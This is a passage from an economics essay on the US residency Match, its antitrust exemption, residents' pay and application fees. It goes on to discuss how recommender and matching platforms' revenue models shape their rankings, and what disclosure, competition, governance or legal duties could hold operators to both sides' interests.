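*Medical Mis-Match*, published by the House Judiciary Committee's majority staff on March 27, 2026, makes the fullest version of the charge, arguing that medical institutions created the Match to limit competition between hospitals. The report's own account of the history complicates this. In 1951, the organisers planned to use an algorithm that penalised students for ranking an ambitious choice first. When students objected, the dean of Harvard Medical School reportedly replied that the organisers had already spent $100,000 on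 it. The students refused to use the official plan and designed an alternative, which kept each match tentative in case a hospital the student preferred had room. The organisers gave in, and the first match used the students' design in 1952.

The rule that now draws the most criticism, the NRMP's "All In" policy, came much later. A study ordered by the NRMP's board in 2009 found that one in seven residents had got their post outside the Match. In response, the NRMP has since 2013 required any programme that uses the Match to try to fill all its posts through it or another national matching plan. Within two years, the number of posts in the Match had grown by more than 2,800, or nearly 11%. An applicant who refuses the assigned post can lose access to the Match for one to three years, or permanently, and nobody can practise medicine in the United States without doing a residency.

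There is a good reason for such rules, since private deals ruined the Newcastle scheme. But the rules also make it harder to tell whether the Match serves its participants. When most graduates joined voluntarily, their participation was evidence that it did. A programme that would lose access to all other residents if it hired one privately may stay in the Match even if it is unhappy with it.

### The lawsuit, the exemption and the repeal bills

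In May 2002, a group of residents sued the NRMP, several teaching hospitals and other medical organisations, including the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals. The residents alleged that the defendants had used the Match to hold down pay and make it uniform. First-year residents earned about $35,700 a year, or roughly $10 an hour according to the complaint.

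In February 2004, a federal judge let the case against most of the main defendants proceed. Two months later, Congress attached an exemption to an unrelated pensions bill. The exemption, quoted in Paul Hastings' *Residency Match Programs for Healthcare Professionals Come Under Antitrust Scrutiny*, makes it lawful under the antitrust laws to "sponsor, conduct, or participate in" a residency matching programme. It also keeps evidence about the Match out of antitrust cases. The judge dismissed the suit that August, so the court never decided whether the Match lowers pay.

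A House subcommittee reopened the question at a hearing on May 14, 2025, recorded in the Judiciary Committee's *The MATCH Monopoly* (2025). Sherman Marek, the lawyer who had filed the 2002 suit, called for repealing the exemption and said that hospitals had always run the Match for their own benefit. Thomas Miller of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggested limiting the exemption or making it conditional. William Feldman, a physician at Harvard, doubted that abolishing the Match would raise pay for all residents.

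Two bills would repeal the exemption and leave the Match itself in place. Representative Victoria Spartz introduced one in April 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*. Senator Mike Lee introduced the other on April 16, 2026, and PolicyRisk's page of the same name showed no further progress at the end of August.

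### What the pay figures show

The House Judiciary Committee staff base much of their case on these comparisons:

| Group | Pay in 2024 | Gap between 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | $66,712 (average) | $9,000 |
| Nurse practitioners | $132,050 (median) | over $39,000 |
| Physician assistants | $133,260 (median) | over $46,000 |
| Licensed physicians | $374,000 (average) | – |

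More than 95% of hospitals also pay all new residents the same starting salary, whatever their specialty. When the University of New Mexico's hospital lost its eight neurosurgery residents in 2019, it hired 23 nurse practitioners and physician assistants to replace them, at about five times the cost.

These figures show that residents are cheap to employ and that their pay varies little, but they don't show that the Match is the cause. The NRMP (2025) responded to the subcommittee in a letter to medical educators, saying that it doesn't set pay or stop applicants from negotiating. The AAMC's *Statement for the Record* (2025) likewise says that programmes or their institutions set pay, and warns that without a match, some applicants might offer to work for very little to secure a post.

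The NRMP is right that no Match rule specifically forbids salary negotiation. Even the House staff accept this, although the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026) says that residents are prohibited from negotiating their salary. But the NRMP's point is incomplete because the rules forbid asking for a commitment before the results come out. An applicant can ask for more money, but cannot get a firm offer from one hospital and use it to bargain with another.

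The staff also point out that residents earned more in 1971 than in 2024, after inflation. The Match was already 19 years old in 1971, so its existence alone cannot explain the fall. Posts also outnumbered applicants in the first match, with 10,400 posts for 6,000 graduating students, but in 2025 there were 43,237 posts for 52,498 registered applicants. That change would probably lower pay in any labour market.

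Jason Melehani, a former Stanford resident, testified that the university had refused to let its orthopaedics department offer a strong candidate more than the standard salary. Stanford's own pay scale prevented the higher offer, not a Match rule. But the Match could be partly responsible if Stanford can keep that scale only because other hospitals cannot make the candidate a competing offer.

The claim that the Match worsens the shortage of doctors is weaker. By the staff's count, at least 9,426 people had no post in 2025 after the Match and the follow-up round for unfilled posts. Even if every post had gone to a different applicant, 9,261 would still have had none, so at most 165 more people could have been placed without creating more posts. The NRMP does not control how many posts hospitals offer. The staff add that low pay may discourage people from studying medicine. This could affect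 who becomes a resident, but it would hardly reduce the number of residents while applicants outnumber posts.

### Would pay rise without the Match?

The House staff cite a 2006 model by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin, in which each hospital sets a salary for a post before it knows who will fill it. Suppose a hospital would gain $10,000 a year from hiring the best applicant instead of an average one. With a personal offer, it could offer the best applicant up to $10,000 extra and would pay it only if that applicant accepted. If it has to set the salary in advance, it pays the extra to whoever gets the post. If a higher salary gives it only an even chance of attracting the best applicant, its expected gain is $5,000, so it will add no more than that.

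In the model, pay falls below any competitive level and becomes more uniform. The best residents lose most and the top hospitals gain most. Hospitals' profits rise by almost as much as pay falls, so the Match mainly transfers money from residents to hospitals. The model therefore supports the complaint about pay much better than the claim that the Match wastes resources.

Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth tested whether matching lowers pay in a 2003 study of medical fellowships, the specialist training that follows residency. Pay was no lower in fellowships that used a match than in those that did not. In *Politicization of Graduate Medical Education* (2026), Dotson and the NRMP's chief operating officer, Curtin, say that this finding discredits the link between matching and low pay.

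That conclusion is too strong. Hospitals tend to pay trainees by year of training, so a fellow hired without a match may be on the same pay scale as one hired through a match. If the residency match lowered pay across the whole scale, comparing the two fellows would not reveal it. The study is good evidence that adding a match to one fellowship does not lower pay there, but it cannot show what would happen to pay if the residency match ended.

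Residents may also accept low pay because good training is valuable. Using data on family medicine, Nikhil Agarwal estimated in 2015 that residents' willingness to pay for desirable programmes lowered their salaries to between $23,000 and $43,000 less than the value of their work. He concluded that the likely cause was the limited number of places at good programmes, not the design of the Match. On this view, hospitals could still pay residents less than their work is worth without the Match.

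Vincent Crawford proposed in 2008 that the Match could allow flexible salaries. Each hospital would rank combinations of applicant and salary, and applicants would do the same with hospitals. For example, a hospital's list might be:

1. Applicant d at $60,000
2. Applicant d at $65,000
3. Applicant d at $70,000
4. Applicant e at $60,000

If hospitals propose, this hospital first offers d $60,000. If d has a better offer, the hospital tries $65,000, then $70,000, and makes an offer to e only if d rejects all three. This lets the hospital bid more for d without promising e the same salary. It removes the problem in Bulow and Levin's model while keeping the central match.

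This might not raise total pay, since a hospital with a fixed budget might pay d more by paying others less. It would also change nothing if each hospital listed one salary for everyone, as Stanford's pay policy would require. But it shows that the NRMP could allow more competition over pay without returning to the rushed offers of the 1940s.

Repealing the exemption might give the NRMP a reason to consider this system, though it would not introduce it. Repeal would also expose hospitals to large claims. One estimate put the possible damages in the 2002 suit as high as $9 billion, and a hospital facing that risk might leave the Match even if it would eventually win in court. The strongest argument for repeal is that no industry should be able to shield a hiring system from legal challenge without showing that it is fair. The evidence that repeal would raise pay is much weaker.

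### Fees for applying

Before residents can be matched, they have to apply and be interviewed. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, argues that the Match solved congestion in offers, but that electronic applications have since created congestion at this earlier stage. In 2025, the median MD student who found a post had sent 37 applications, and the median MD student who did not had sent 50. The House staff blame the ban on early commitments, which leaves applicants unsure where they stand. That may contribute, but job sites get crowded without such a ban.

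Most applicants use the AAMC's Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), which charges $11 for each of the first 30 applications and $30 for each one after that. Someone who sends 37 therefore pays

30 × $11 + 7 × $30 = $540.

The higher charge after 30 applications gives applicants a reason to stop, as a congestion charge would. But the AAMC keeps the money, so it earns more when anxious applicants continue applying.

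A proposed class action reported in September 2026 accuses the AAMC of monopolising these services and overcharging applicants. The doctor bringing it paid $1,691 for 81 applications. According to the complaint, the AAMC takes in about $120 million a year from ERAS, four times the "more than $30 million" given in a document that the House staff cite. Roth also describes a suit filed in July 2026 by Thalamus, a software company that works with the AAMC, which alleges unfair competition. The defendants are Liaison International, which runs the competing service ResidencyCAS, and a doctor who helped launch that service. No court has yet established the allegations in either case.

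Competition between application services may do little for applicants, because applicants do not choose the service. The AAMC explains that specialty societies recommend a service to their programmes so that all the programmes in a specialty use the same one. This is convenient, but a student applying in dermatology has to use whichever service the dermatology programmes use. A rival service therefore has to win over the programmes, even though applicants pay the fees.

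### What the operator of a recommender may maximise

The operator of a commercial recommender faces the same temptation, and how it charges affects which matches it prefers. On the earlier job site, sending all ten seekers to employer P led to fewer hires than dividing them between P and Q. The table shows what the site would earn on average from each choice.

| | Everyone sees P | Five see each employer |
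|---|---|---|
| Suitable applications | 6 | 5.5 |
| Hires | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Revenue at $10 per suitable application | $60 | $55 |
| Revenue at $100 per hire | $100 | $196 |

A site that charges per application earns more by sending all the seekers to P. If it charges per hire, its interest is much closer to the seekers'. But it then has to find out who got hired, and employers could avoid the fee by hiding their hires.

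A subscription may seem to solve this, since people stop paying for a service that doesn't help them. But on a dating site, people also stop paying when they find a partner. Suppose a site charges $20 a month and can use one of three ranking methods:

| Method | Leave each month with a partner | Leave each month disappointed | Average stay | Revenue per user | Eventually find a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
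| A | 15% | 5% | 5 months | $100 | 75% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 10 months | $200 | 50% |
| C | 2% | 18% | 5 months | $100 | 10% |

The average stay is one month divided by the total share of users who leave each month. Method B keeps users longest and earns the most, although A is better for them. The operator also can't use retention to tell A from C, because users leave equally quickly under both, even though most leave with a partner under A and most leave disappointed under C.

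Counting matches could mislead the operator too. If B produced more mutual likes each month but fewer lasting relationships, it would also look like the best method by that measure. An operator interested in users' long-term benefit would have to ask people why they left, and perhaps contact them again months later.

Retention is a better guide where users usually leave because the service has failed them. On Wantedly Visit, for example, trying to keep candidates gave the operator a reason to help those whom the old ranking neglected. An employer that hires repeatedly may also stay because a site works well. Retention can therefore suit one side of a market and not the other. A job site operator that considers only retention will tend to serve employers who return every year better than job seekers who hope not to need the site again.

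### Ranking one's own goods

The operator's conflict of interest is greater when it sells some of the items it ranks. Suppose a craft site earns a $3 commission when it sells a potter's mug and $8 when it sells its own. If a shopper is 30% likely to buy the potter's mug when shown it and 15% likely to buy the site's, showing the potter's mug earns the site $0.90 on average and showing its own earns $1.20. A site that maximises revenue will show its own mug, even though shoppers are half as likely to buy it.

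There is evidence that operators favour their own products. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping comparison service in search results and demoting rival services. According to the Commission, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. In a 2023 study, Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than other products that were similar on the measures they could observe. Amazon's products might have been better in ways the researchers could not observe, so this is weaker evidence of deliberate favouritism.

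A 2019 EU regulation required platforms to explain to sellers the main factors that determine their ranking, whether payment affects it, and how the platform treats its own goods differently from theirs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, partly because later laws overlap with it. One of these, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms above a certain size to tell users the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. The Digital Markets Act goes further and forbids companies the Commission has named as gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from others.

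Most of these duties concern what platforms disclose, and the ban on favouring one's own goods covers only a few very large companies. None of them determines how much weight a job site should give to job seekers relative to employers. A site that sells nothing of its own could rank the highest-bidding employers first, explain this clearly, and still comply with the rules on ranking.

### What could hold an operator to both sides' interests

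Disclosure is the easiest duty to impose, but it does little for people with no alternative. A seller who learns that payment affects ranking can decide whether to pay or move to another site. The residency match publishes its algorithm, and according to Dotson and Curtin, NRMP policy requires programmes to disclose their contracts during recruitment, but applicants who know exactly what a hospital pays can still be unable to get more. Publishing salaries may even make it easier for hospitals to keep their pay in line with each other's.

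Competition gives an operator a stronger reason to treat people well, but mainly those who can choose between platforms. In a 2006 model by Mark Armstrong, platforms compete hard for the side whose members each join only one platform. The other side joins every platform to reach those members, and so gets worse terms. Residency applicants are in a position similar to the second side's when they pay for whichever application service a specialty has chosen.

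Users also have to be able to recognise a better service. A rival dating site using method A would help more people find a partner than one using method B, but new users might not know this when choosing. Learning from user data creates another problem. In 2023, Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Nika Haghtalab modelled two platforms that compete for users and learn from their behaviour. They found that competition did not fully align the outcome with users' interests, whether the platforms shared their data or kept it separate.

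Splitting a matching market between operators also has a drawback. If a seeker uses one clearinghouse and an employer uses another, the two can be a blocking pair that neither clearinghouse can detect. The merger of the osteopathic doctors' match into the main one was a step towards monopoly, as the House staff say, but it also let a single procedure consider everyone's rankings together. Competition is therefore a better remedy for recommenders, since people can use several at once, than for clearinghouses, which work best when everyone joins.

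Shared governance suits a single operator better, because it gives people a say without requiring them to leave. Students changed the algorithm in 1951, and pressure from student groups helped persuade the NRMP's board to change it again in the 1990s. NRMP's *CEO Message 2025-2026* (2026) describes its governance as "physician-led and multi-stakeholder" and reports that 87% of survey respondents trusted it to run the Match correctly. That figure combines both sides of the market, so it doesn't show whether applicants trust the NRMP as much as employers do.

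A seat on the board also doesn't give residents power over pay. The students won changes to the algorithm, but hospitals still set salaries. Residents have turned to unions for power over pay, and 27% of those surveyed in 2025 said they belonged to one, compared with about 10% of residents in 2019. At the 2025 hearing, Feldman said that unions had won pay rises and housing allowances. James Lin, who runs a training institute in Pennsylvania, replied that small rural hospitals could not afford union wages. Collective bargaining has the advantage of addressing pay directly while leaving the Match in place. Few users of recommenders have anything comparable, since job seekers on a website rarely know each other and may leave within a month.

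A legal duty can protect people who have neither an alternative nor a vote. It works best when a court can tell whether the operator has broken it, as with a ban on favouring one's own goods. Even then, enforcement can be slow. The Google case took almost fourteen years from the start of the investigation to the final judgment. A general duty to serve both sides fairly would be much harder to enforce, because a judge would have to decide how to weigh a job seeker's gain against an employer's.

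For the residency match, Miller's suggestion of a conditional exemption seems better than keeping the present exemption or repealing it. Congress could continue to protect the central match, which prevents early offers, on condition that the NRMP allowed flexible salaries and gave applicants a fixed share of seats on its board. Hospitals could then not be sued for taking part, but could still be sued for agreeing to fix pay. The NRMP argues that the exemption already works this way and does not encourage price-fixing. If so, it would lose little if Congress wrote this into the law and let courts consider evidence about the Match in pay-fixing cases.

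The most useful duty for a recommender may be to measure what happens to people after they use it. A dating site that had to report how many users left with a partner could not present method B's longer stays as success, and a job site that had to report hires as well as applications would reveal when it was sending everyone to P. Operators could still choose their own objective, but users, rivals and regulators could see which side it disadvantaged.
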